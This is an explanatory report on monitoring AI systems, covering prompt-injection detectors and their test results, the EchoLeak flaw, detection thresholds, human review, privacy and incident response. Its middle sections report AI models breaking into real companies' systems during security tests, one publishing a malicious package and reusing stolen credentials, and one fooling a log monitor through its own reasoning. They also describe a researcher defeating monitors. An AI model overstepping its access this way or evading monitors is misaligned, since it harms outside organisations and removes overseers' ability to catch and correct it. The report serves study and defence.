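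In Priya's case, the mail server is the last place to stop the contract from being sent. It could hold back a first message to an unknown address, but staff send many of those for good reasons.

### How well the detectors do in published tests

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, is a widely used test that puts an agent in a simulated office with email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. It gives the agent 97 tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads, which produces 629 attack cases. It records how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent still completes its ordinary work.

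*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two open-source checks from Meta. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that reads incoming text. AlignmentCheck uses a larger language model to read the agent's reasoning and actions and judge whether they still serve the user's request. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a general-purpose model to find planted instructions and remove them before the agent reads the text.

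| Check | Test | Attacks detected or stopped | Harmless cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector tried in *AgentDojo* | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent | Attackers succeeded in about 8% of cases | Tasks completed fell from about 69% to 41% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Developers' set of English jailbreaks | 97.5% detected | 1% wrongly flagged |
| AlignmentCheck | Developers' set of hijacked agents | More than 80% detected | Less than 4% wrongly flagged |
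| PromptArmor | AgentDojo | More than 99% detected | Less than 1% wrongly flagged |

A detection rate is of little use without a measure of how much the detector disrupts the agent's work. The detector in the first row stopped most attacks, but it also interrupted so much harmless work that the agent became far less useful. Meta's two checks did better in combination. In Meta's own AgentDojo run, they cut the attackers' success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%.

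PromptArmor's error rates are the lowest in the table, but they come from one test whose planted instructions resemble each other. The accuracy of leading detectors fell to about 60%, not far above guessing, on 339 harmless sentences that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote for *InjecGuard* using words common in attacks, such as "ignore". A mailbox like Priya's is probably somewhere between the two tests in difficulty. Researchers have also got past most of the published filters they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

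All these results date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones used in the tested agents. The ranking of methods will probably hold longer than the percentages. Checks that compare an action with the user's request use information that a text classifier lacks, so they can catch an attack even when its wording is new.

### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS as checklists

Security teams often decide what to monitor by working through a public list of threats. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second. Other entries include excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools or permissions than it needs, and unbounded consumption, which covers floods of requests.

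The team takes each entry and asks which record would contain evidence of it. For Priya's assistant, the result might look like this.

| OWASP entry | Record the team needs |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Full text of each email and retrieved file |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Outgoing messages, their recipients and any links |
| Excessive agency | Each tool request, with the user request that led to it |
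| Unbounded consumption | Number of requests from each account |

An empty cell in the second column would mean that the company could suffer the attack without recording it. For some entries, the company needs a permissions review rather than a record. If Priya's assistant has permission to delete files but never needs to, a review will reveal the fault before the assistant deletes anything, whereas a monitor has nothing to flag until it does.

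MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains a second catalogue, called ATLAS. It groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, from early reconnaissance to stealing data, and includes documented cases. Grouping them this way helps a team check for gaps in its detection across a whole attack. To steal Priya's contract, an attacker has to plant the text and get the assistant to read it, find the contract and send it out. A company with four detectors on incoming mail and none on outgoing messages has covered only the first of these stages.

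A company can't use either catalogue to estimate how often it will face an attack or to decide where to set a threshold. Both mostly describe what people have already seen, so a team that builds monitors only from them will have few that detect anything new.

### Scheduled probing and the EchoLeak flaw

A scheduled probe looks for weaknesses without waiting for an attacker to use them. For example, the company could send harmless test messages to a dummy mailbox every night, each with a hidden instruction to add a certain word to the summary. The word's presence in a summary would show that the assistant obeyed the hidden instruction, and a missing flag would show that the detector failed to catch it.

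The team knows the right answer for every test message, so it can measure the detector's miss rate. It can't do this on live traffic when nobody knows how many attacks there were. Suppose the detector flags all 50 test messages. If it missed 6% of such messages on average, it would have only about a 4.5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of catching all 50. The team can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 6%, but only for messages like the ones it sent. Sending the same messages after each update also shows whether the update has broken the detector.

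Outside researchers can find flaws that a company's own tests don't cover. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw they later named EchoLeak. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email, and Copilot might then disclose internal data while answering an unrelated question, even if the employee had not clicked on anything.

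Microsoft already used a classifier to detect planted instructions and restricted links to outside sites. Aim Security's researchers combined several weaknesses to get past these and other checks. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers. The flaw became public in June 2025, about five months after the first report. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

EchoLeak is similar to Priya's case, except that the data would have left through Copilot's answer instead of the email tool, so a check on tool requests alone would have missed it. Monitoring also played no part in its discovery, since there was apparently no attack to detect.

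### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several AI companies learned that their models had broken into outsiders' computers during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret. The security firm Irregular had built the test environments. In the Anthropic cases, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

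Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which AI models attacked real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to continue its attack.

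PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. This third-party check was the only automatic one known to have intervened during any of the three attacks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic discovered the incidents by reading old logs. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 23 July Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the logs for about three months.

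The first review missed an incident because the AI agent used to search for transcripts with possible internet access overlooked a group of them. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator, and found this fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

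| Company | When it happened | How it came to light | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Second review of logs, in August | Seven months |
| Anthropic, first three | April onwards | Review of logs on 23–24 July | Up to three months |
| Google | May | Irregular told the developers in late July | Two months |
| Meta | May, by one report | Irregular told the developers in late July | Two months |

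Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes how Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Google had not disclosed this earlier because it considered that "the model acted appropriately" and had taken no information. A monitor, however, needed to flag the first attempt to log in to a stranger's system, before anyone could know how the model would behave once inside.

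Meta has given less detail. It confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes to a configuration error. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company promised a full account once its investigation was complete. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was "taken aback" by how long detection had taken and by the lack of real-time monitoring.

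Irregular later confirmed that the breaches at all four companies, including some at OpenAI separate from the Hugging Face case, were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the problem was mainly one of managing a supplier, but dates the incidents to May, which cannot be right for all of Anthropic's. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew of the configuration error until Anthropic's review in July, and it informed Irregular on 27 July. Irregular's warning to the other developers in late July therefore probably resulted from that review. If so, Anthropic's search of its own logs exposed failures that several other companies had not detected.

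### Which monitors would have raised a flag

A simple scheduled check could have caught the error before any model ran, by trying to open an outside web page from within the test environment and raising an alert if the page loaded. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access and real-time log monitoring among the measures that could have helped.

A ban on outside connections only works if someone has decided that the environment should be closed. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that such tests typically have internet access. One side might therefore have seen an open connection as normal. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment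 and security efforts* (2026). A ban could not have helped there, so a monitor would have had to judge the actions themselves.

Anthropic tested how well its existing monitors could do this by running them on the logs of the first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers normally stop users from carrying out attacks with Claude. Auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code, checks each proposed action before it takes effect. The third monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review logs afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour.

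| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| After-the-fact review, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, no share reported |

The cyber classifiers can detect an attack but not whether the target has agreed to it. They look best because a single flagged turn ends the session, but they also flagged many turns before the models had reached the public internet, when the models were doing what the test required. Anthropic does not use them in these tests because they would flag too much.

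Auto mode blocks one action at a time and lets the agent try something else, but asks the user for approval after three blocks in a row. If every action had the same independent chance of being blocked, three in a row would take about 7 actions on average for Mythos 5 and 11 for Opus 4.7, but about 3,100 for the internal model. That model had already backed away from a real company by action 1,238. These are rough estimates, because real blocks come in clusters and an agent may change course after one, but they show how quickly the approval step becomes useless as the block rate falls. Anthropic thinks the internal model's block rate was low because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

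The after-the-fact monitor failed on the most serious of the three incidents. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%.

Removing the reasoning from what a monitor reads would not help in every case. A monitor that read only actions would have caught Mythos 5, but it might well have missed the internal model, because the actual monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic also relied at first on what the models wrote. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

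Anthropic also says that the monitors it has since built to block escapes from test environments "reliably" catch these behaviours. It gives no detection rate for the new monitors, and no false positive rate for any monitor in this comparison. Because Anthropic knew about the incidents when it built the new monitors, their success on the same logs is weak evidence that they would catch a different failure.

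The Hugging Face break-in differed in both its cause and how it was discovered. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that an AI agent system carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had identified the intruder as an AI agent before it knew which model was responsible.

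OpenAI had its own earlier evidence. Its technical report on the break-in describes agents using Artifactory to communicate with one another in May, and an outage in early July after agents had compromised Artifactory. In late May, an internal team saw models reach the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An alert followed in June, but the evaluation continued.

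## Thresholds, false alarms, human review and privacy

When violations are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly harmless cases, so anyone who receives a flag has to decide whether to believe it. This applies to detectors for jailbreaks, insults and encouragement of self-harm.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a day, and 100 of them break its rules. A detector catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations. It raises 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its flags are right. If b is the base rate,

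precision = (b × share of violations caught) / (b × share of violations caught + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

Catching all 100 violations would raise the precision only to 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could produce only 90 false alarms in the million, a false positive rate of about 0.009%.

The same detector would do far better on a test in which half the conversations were violations.

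| How common violations are | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A false positive rate of 1% may be optimistic. *PGuard* reports that five guard models flagged between 5% and 15% of the prompts in WildChat, which the developers treated as harmless traffic. If a guard wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. All five guards flagged fewer answers than prompts (WildGuard flagged 1.4% of answers and 5.5% of prompts), so an operator can avoid many flags by checking the chatbot's answers instead of the user's prompts.

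### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more violations. An operator can choose between them by comparing the cost of each error. Let F be the cost of a false flag, M the cost of a missed violation and p the probability that a conversation is a violation. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

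p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false flag costs £2 in staff time and a missed violation does £1,000 of harm. The threshold is 0.2%, so a list of flags with a precision of 0.9% is worth reading. Checking all 10,089 flags would cost about £20,000 and find 90 violations, at £224 each. If a flag instead blocked the answer, and wrongly blocking a customer cost £50, the threshold would be 4.8%. An operator might therefore send a conversation to a reviewer at a low probability of violation but block it only at a higher one. *PGuard* lets each application respond to a flag with a report, an interruption or an attempt to steer the answer. It also sets separate thresholds for prompts and answers, and for text and images.

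The formula needs a probability, which a guard's score usually isn't. For a guard trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a score of 0.9 might mean nine-to-one odds of harm in such a mixture. In the chatbot's traffic, harmless conversations outnumber violations by 9,999 to one, so the same evidence implies a probability of only about 0.09%. The operator has to calibrate the scores on a labelled sample of its own traffic and recalibrate them when the traffic changes.

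M is harder to estimate, because a missed insult does far less harm than a missed encouragement to suicide, and the person harmed is rarely the one who pays for the reviews. An operator may instead set the threshold by how many flags its staff can read. At two minutes each, 10,089 flags take 336 hours, or a full day's work for 42 people. A team of ten would have to raise the threshold or shorten the list another way.

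### Fast checks first, slow checks second

An inline check has to be fast because the user is waiting. Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. At 50 tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning would delay every answer by four seconds. Smaller models and add-ons to the chatbot avoid this delay, but they are less able to judge difficult cases. *PGuard* saves further time by scoring an answer only once every ten tokens, on the grounds that harm usually takes a phrase or a passage to develop. However, up to nine more tokens can appear before the next check.

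A cascade runs a fast check on every conversation and a slower one only on those the fast check flags. If the fast check uses one unit of compute per conversation and the slow one uses 100, a cascade that flags 1% of conversations uses an average of two units per conversation. Running the slow check on everything would use 100.

The second stage also removes false alarms. Suppose it keeps 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

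| Detector | Violations caught, out of 100 | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 1% false positive rate | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One stage, 0.1% false positive rate | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1% first stage, then second stage | 85.5 | 500 | 14.6% |
| More sensitive first stage, then second stage | 93.1 | 2,500 | 3.6% |

The last row assumes a first stage that catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. The cascade can't catch violations that the first stage misses, which is a reason to make that stage sensitive and use the second to filter out the false alarms.

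These figures assume that the two stages err independently. If both misclassify talk of preventing overdoses as encouragement, the second will confirm the first's false alarms. If the second stage kept half of the false flags instead of 5%, precision would be only 1.7%. Two guards trained on the same examples could easily share such mistakes.

*PGuard* reports a test of a cascade in which the add-on passed suspicious answers to a second, reasoning guard. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the average score rose from 95.16 to 96.72. The whole gain came from better precision, because the second guard never received the violations that the add-on had missed. On answers to the simple instructions in Alpaca, the add-on flagged 0.215%, and the system blocked 0.056% after the second check. This cut the number of answers the second guard had to check by about 99.8%. The saving would be smaller on messier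 traffic such as WildChat, where the add-on's versions flagged around 5% of answers. At that rate, the second guard would have more than 20 times as many answers to check.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also used a cascade to search for break-ins by Claude models. The first stage removed about 98% of the 481 million transcripts, but one person would still have needed about 77 working years to read the remaining 9.2 million at one minute each.

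### How well people review flags

Human reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who correctly judges 95% of harmful conversations and 95% of harmless ones performs as well as the second stage in the table. If that person reviewed the original 10,089 flags, they would correctly confirm about 85 violations and wrongly confirm about 500 harmless conversations. If they reviewed only the flags confirmed by an automated second stage, about 76% of those they confirmed would be violations, again assuming independent errors.

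Reviewers may also become less accurate when most flags are wrong. Much of the evidence for this "alert fatigue" comes from hospitals and clinics. A 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues examined how primary care clinicians responded to reminders from medical software. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same encounter. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. This suggests that an AI monitor should group repeated flags about the same behaviour, although clinicians may sometimes be right to ignore a reminder.

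Rarity can cause people to miss things even when they aren't tired. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a conversation is a different task from searching an image, but a reviewer whose list is 0.9% violations is looking for something about as rare.

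The information reviewers receive also affects their verdicts, as it did when Sap and colleagues told people the likely dialect of a tweet. A reviewer who sees one flagged sentence may reach a different verdict from one who reads the whole conversation. But more context takes longer to read and exposes more of the user's private life.

Speed also limits human review. Rao and colleagues cite Roman Yampolskiy's warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of a system they monitor live. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report of a case in which a monitor flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Even when flagging and review start promptly, an agent may keep working for hours unless the software can pause it while someone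 decides what to do.

### The privacy cost of logs

Every false alarm that a person reviews exposes a conversation that broke no rule. With the single detector, staff would read 9,999 such conversations a day to find 90 violations. The automated second stage reduces the 9,999 to 500, so better precision protects privacy as well as saving time.

Storing the conversations creates a privacy risk even if nobody reads them, since a thief or a court order could expose them. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who expect models to handle more private information as their uses expand, for instance in therapy apps. Removing names may not be enough to protect users. The report also cites a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could identify its user even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing. If a log shows that an agent booked a clinic appointment at 9:14 and a train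 to a small town at 9:20, someone who knows the traveller might be able to identify them without a name.

Deleting logs sooner reduces this risk but limits later review. Anthropic discovered January's break-in in August, which would have been impossible if it had deleted the records after 90 days. Those logs came from its own tests, so keeping them exposed few private conversations, if any, but the same retention period would be harder to justify for a therapy app.

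Aggregate analysis is a compromise between monitoring and privacy. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations, leaving out identifying details, and then groups similar summaries. A model describes each group, and the system excludes groups that are too small. An analyst might learn that many users asked for help appealing against a benefits decision, without reading any of their messages. Software still has to process the conversations, so Clio limits what staff see more than what the company collects.

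In exchange, the analyst loses detail. Clio's developers, quoted by Rao and colleagues, call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The loss matters most for rare violations. If each group had to contain at least 200 conversations (an invented figure), the 100 violations in the example could not form their own group, even if they were all alike, and might be hidden in a larger group of harmless conversations on the same subject. Clio is therefore better suited to discovering a widespread pattern that no existing rule covers than to catching a single dangerous exchange. Its developers also caution that patterns found in one company's traffic may not hold for other AI systems.

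Privacy also limits what outsiders can check. According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and its promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

### Testing the monitor

An operator can count its false alarms by reviewing its flags, but it cannot count missed violations that way. One remedy is to add seeded cases, which are artificial violations like the nightly test messages for an email assistant. Including some in the reviewers' list tests the reviewers as well as the software. If a team confirms 45 of 50 seeded violations, it has missed 10% of them. Seeding also makes violations less rare, which might help reviewers stay alert.

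Old incidents can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's wider search found all four break-ins the company already knew about. This is reassuring but weak evidence about the search's miss rate, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The first stage could also forward only transcripts with visible signs of internet access.

Random audits of unflagged traffic can reveal violations that nobody anticipated, but they work poorly when violations are rare. In the example, the detector misses 10 violations among about 990,000 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 10,000 of these conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one violation. If the sample contains none, the operator can be 95% confident only that the detector missed fewer than about 300. The detector might then have caught 90 violations out of 390,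 or 23%, instead of the 90% the operator hoped for.

Concentrating the audit on conversations that scored just below the threshold is more efficient than sampling at random. If eight of the ten missed violations were among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations, auditors who read all of those would find eight, whereas a random 20,000 would contain 0.2 on average. The operator still needs some random checks, because a detector can give a very low score to a new kind of violation.

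All of these checks rely on accurate records. Rein argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display an AI agent's activity as critical to security, because an agent that could alter its own log could hide what it had done. Rein thinks current agents still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's monitoring

Outside reviewers can test assumptions that a company's own staff share. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors did not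 cover the researcher's planning notes, and would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had. METR therefore judged that the models of the time, which needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, would find it very hard to defeat the monitors in the same way.

METR was more critical in its October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The report includes evaluations of Anthropic's internal monitoring and a list of limitations. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods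 would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not a new test of the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions.

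Anthropic does not appear to have answered the criticism of its monitoring directly. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The October reviewers had started work under the earlier terms, without this access. Future reviewers who have it could examine how the monitors perform instead of relying on the company's account.

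Readers will still have to take part of any such review on trust. METR's separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was published with redactions, and a UK parliamentary committee asked the company to explain them. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

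## Incident response, disclosure and audit for security and bias

After someone confirms a flag, the organisation has to limit the harm, fix the cause and tell the people affected. Security teams have an established routine for this, but many organisations have no equivalent for an AI system's behaviour. A participant in NIST's workshops, quoted by Rao and colleagues, found it "unclear" what the plan was once a monitor detected an anomaly.

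*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* recommends handling AI incidents through the organisation's existing security response process, with data scientists, lawyers and communications staff on the team. The steps are identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned.

### A gap in loan approvals as an incident

Suppose a bank updates its loan model on 1 March. By mid-April 4,000 people from each group have applied, and the new model has approved 65% of group 0 and 45% of group 1. The old model approved 59% and 55%. The bank tolerates a 10-point gap, and its monitor has just flagged the change. The table compares the bank's response with a security team's response to an email whose hidden instructions made an AI assistant leak a contract.

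| Step | Leaked contract | Gap in loan approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Send a similar test email and see whether the assistant obeys | Recount from the log and check how the bank assigned people to groups |
| Severity | Score what an attacker could read, change or shut down | Estimate how many people lost a loan and what that cost them |
| Containment | Switch off the assistant's email tool | Return to the old model, or have staff review refusals |
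| Repair | Block the route the attacker used and test again | Find the cause, change the model and reconsider past refusals |
| Disclosure | Tell the assistant's maker privately, then the public after a repair | Tell the applicants, and the regulator where the law requires it |
| Review | Ask why the detector missed the email | Ask why the bank did not test the update on stored applications |

Much of security incident response also applies to bias. The bank needs logs, because without a record of each application, decision and model version it could not trace the gap to 1 March. It also needs a named owner for the incident. In many US lenders only the compliance team can see group data, while developers control the model, so neither could manage the whole response alone. Reports from outsiders are as useful for bias as for security, as journalists showed when they examined Amsterdam's welfare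 model.

### When people disagree about whether a gap is a fault

A security team can often find out whether a flaw is real by repeating the attack, but a recount could confirm the bank's 20-point gap and still leave open whether the bank had done anything wrong.

The earlier table of invented loan decisions shows why. The bank approved 44 of 100 applicants in group 0 and 56 of 100 in group 1, but in both groups it approved 80% of those who would repay. Suppose it closed the gap by approving six more applicants who would repay in group 0 and refusing six more who would repay in group 1. Both groups would then have 50 approvals, but the approval rates among people who would repay would be 95% in group 0 and 70% in group 1. The change would be a repair under demographic parity but a new incident under equalized odds.

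The bank has to choose its measure and tolerance before monitoring flags the model, and someone with authority over lending policy should make the choice. If the bank chose afterwards, the people who would have to pay for the repair could pick a measure that the model passes.

### Severity scores designed for security

Security teams rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes as the industry standard. CVSS scores each flaw out of 10. The base score covers features of the flaw that stay constant. Optional adjustments cover features that change over time, such as whether a fix exists, or that depend on the user's own systems.

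In version 3.1, the impact of a flaw that affects only the component containing it is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If anyone on the internet can easily read confidential data without a password, C is 0.56, the other two are 0, and the impact is about 3.6. The ease of the attack adds another 3.9, for a score of 7.5.

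The bank's model leaks no data, nobody can tamper with its data, and it stays online. CVSS therefore rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability at 0, which makes the whole score 0. Even if a reviewer argued that skewed decisions are a loss of integrity, the score would not reflect how many people the bank refused or what they lost.

CVSS also fits other AI problems poorly. *CORTEX* (2025) points out that CVSS cannot include AI-specific risks and does not follow a system through its life cycle, although drift can change how serious a weakness is. The paper proposes a composite risk score instead.

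### Containment and repair without a patch

Switching off an assistant's email tool is inconvenient, but it stops the leak. The bank's options are less clear. Returning to the old model would lose whatever the update improved, and it would not help if the gap came from a change in the applicants. Sending refusals to staff could introduce other biases, since Amsterdam's caseworkers had their own.

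A software company can usually fix a vulnerability by correcting the faulty code, but a biased model may have no faulty code to correct. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that fixing a model can mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. The bank might also remove an input that acts as a proxy for group membership. Any of these changes would alter decisions about other people, and in Narla's tests a fairness correction sometimes widened a gap that had been small.

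The bank also has to deal with decisions it has already made. Group 1 would have received 800 more loans at group 0's approval rate, but the statistics do not show which applicants should have received them. The bank therefore cannot identify everyone the gap harmed, although it could identify the owner of a leaked contract.

The bank could get a list of names by running the refused applications through the old model. If the old model would have approved 600 people in group 1 whom the new model refused, the bank could offer those 600 a fresh decision. The list would be only as fair as the old model, which had its own gap, and it would exclude anyone whom both models refused.

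### How long to wait before telling people

Security researchers often report a flaw privately and wait a fixed period before publishing it, so that the company has time to repair it before attackers learn about it. Cattell and colleagues cite the example of Google researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal training data and gave OpenAI the standard 90 days before publishing.

This reason for secrecy mostly doesn't apply to the loan gap, which harms applicants without any attacker. Keeping the gap secret would mainly protect the bank's reputation, while applicants who knew about it could complain or go to another lender. The bank might still need a short delay to check the figures and protect applicants' privacy.

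A deadline is still useful because it is easy to put off fixing a bias problem that draws little attention, but 90 days may be too short to confirm that a fix worked. The earlier betting test needed about 1,900 pairs to detect a gap between approval rates of 52% and 48%, and ruling out a gap of that size takes a similar amount of data. A small lender with 20 applicants a day from its smaller group would need about 95 days to collect that many pairs.

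### Twitter's bias bounty and its successors

A bias bounty pays outsiders to find bias, as a bug bounty pays them to find security flaws. Kucenko, Dennler and He searched for such programmes in November 2024 and found five (*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, 2025).

| Organiser | Year | Task | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Find harms in its image-cropping model | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit | 2022 | Build an image classifier that works equally well across groups | $16,000 |
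| US Department of Defense | 2024 | Find bias in a language model by chatting with it | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, a security platform | 2024 | Find bias in customers' language models, by invitation | Depends on the bias found |
| Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | 2024 | Several contests, including one on harmful chatbot answers | About $10,000 per contest |

Twitter's programme began with public complaints from users in October 2020 that its photo-cropping model did not treat everyone equally. The company's own analysis confirmed this, and Twitter had already begun to phase the model out when the contest opened in August 2021. Participants received the model and its code and had a week to submit their findings.

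Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winner altered pictures of faces and showed that the model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. The runner-up found that the model rarely picked people with white hair as the focus of a group photo, and the third-placed entry showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. The contest added to what the company knew, because age, disability and script had received less attention than race and gender.

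Twitter also had to write a rubric for scoring the severity of bias, which it based partly on existing frameworks for privacy and security risks. Judges awarded points for the type of harm and multiplied them according to the damage, the number of people affected and other criteria. They considered how likely a harm was if it arose without an attacker, or how little skill it required if it was a deliberate attack. The rubric could therefore give a high score to harms that involved no attacker, which CVSS is not designed to measure.

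The rubric reflected Twitter's priorities, though. Stereotyping and under-representation earned more points than economic harm, so a gap in loan approvals would have started with a low score. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US advocacy group, also objected that awarding extra points for the number of people affected discourages participants from looking for harm to small groups, such as transgender people. Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, which made it harder for others to learn how the rubric worked in practice. The company said it would use the rubric in its own risk assessments, but Kucenko and colleagues found no later public bounty from Twitter.

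Other critics thought the contest avoided the most important systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* called the cropping model unimportant compared with the algorithms that rank posts or match users to ads. Prizes averaged $1,400 per winner.

Kucenko and colleagues found no other company that had run a bias bounty on its own AI tool, although the research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would offer one in 2022. A company might fear that a bounty would look like an admission of bias, or that it would have to check many poor reports. A company also has less to gain from a bias bounty than from a security bounty. AlgorithmWatch's critic argued that the people harmed by bias are often not paying customers and that regulators rarely enforce the rules.

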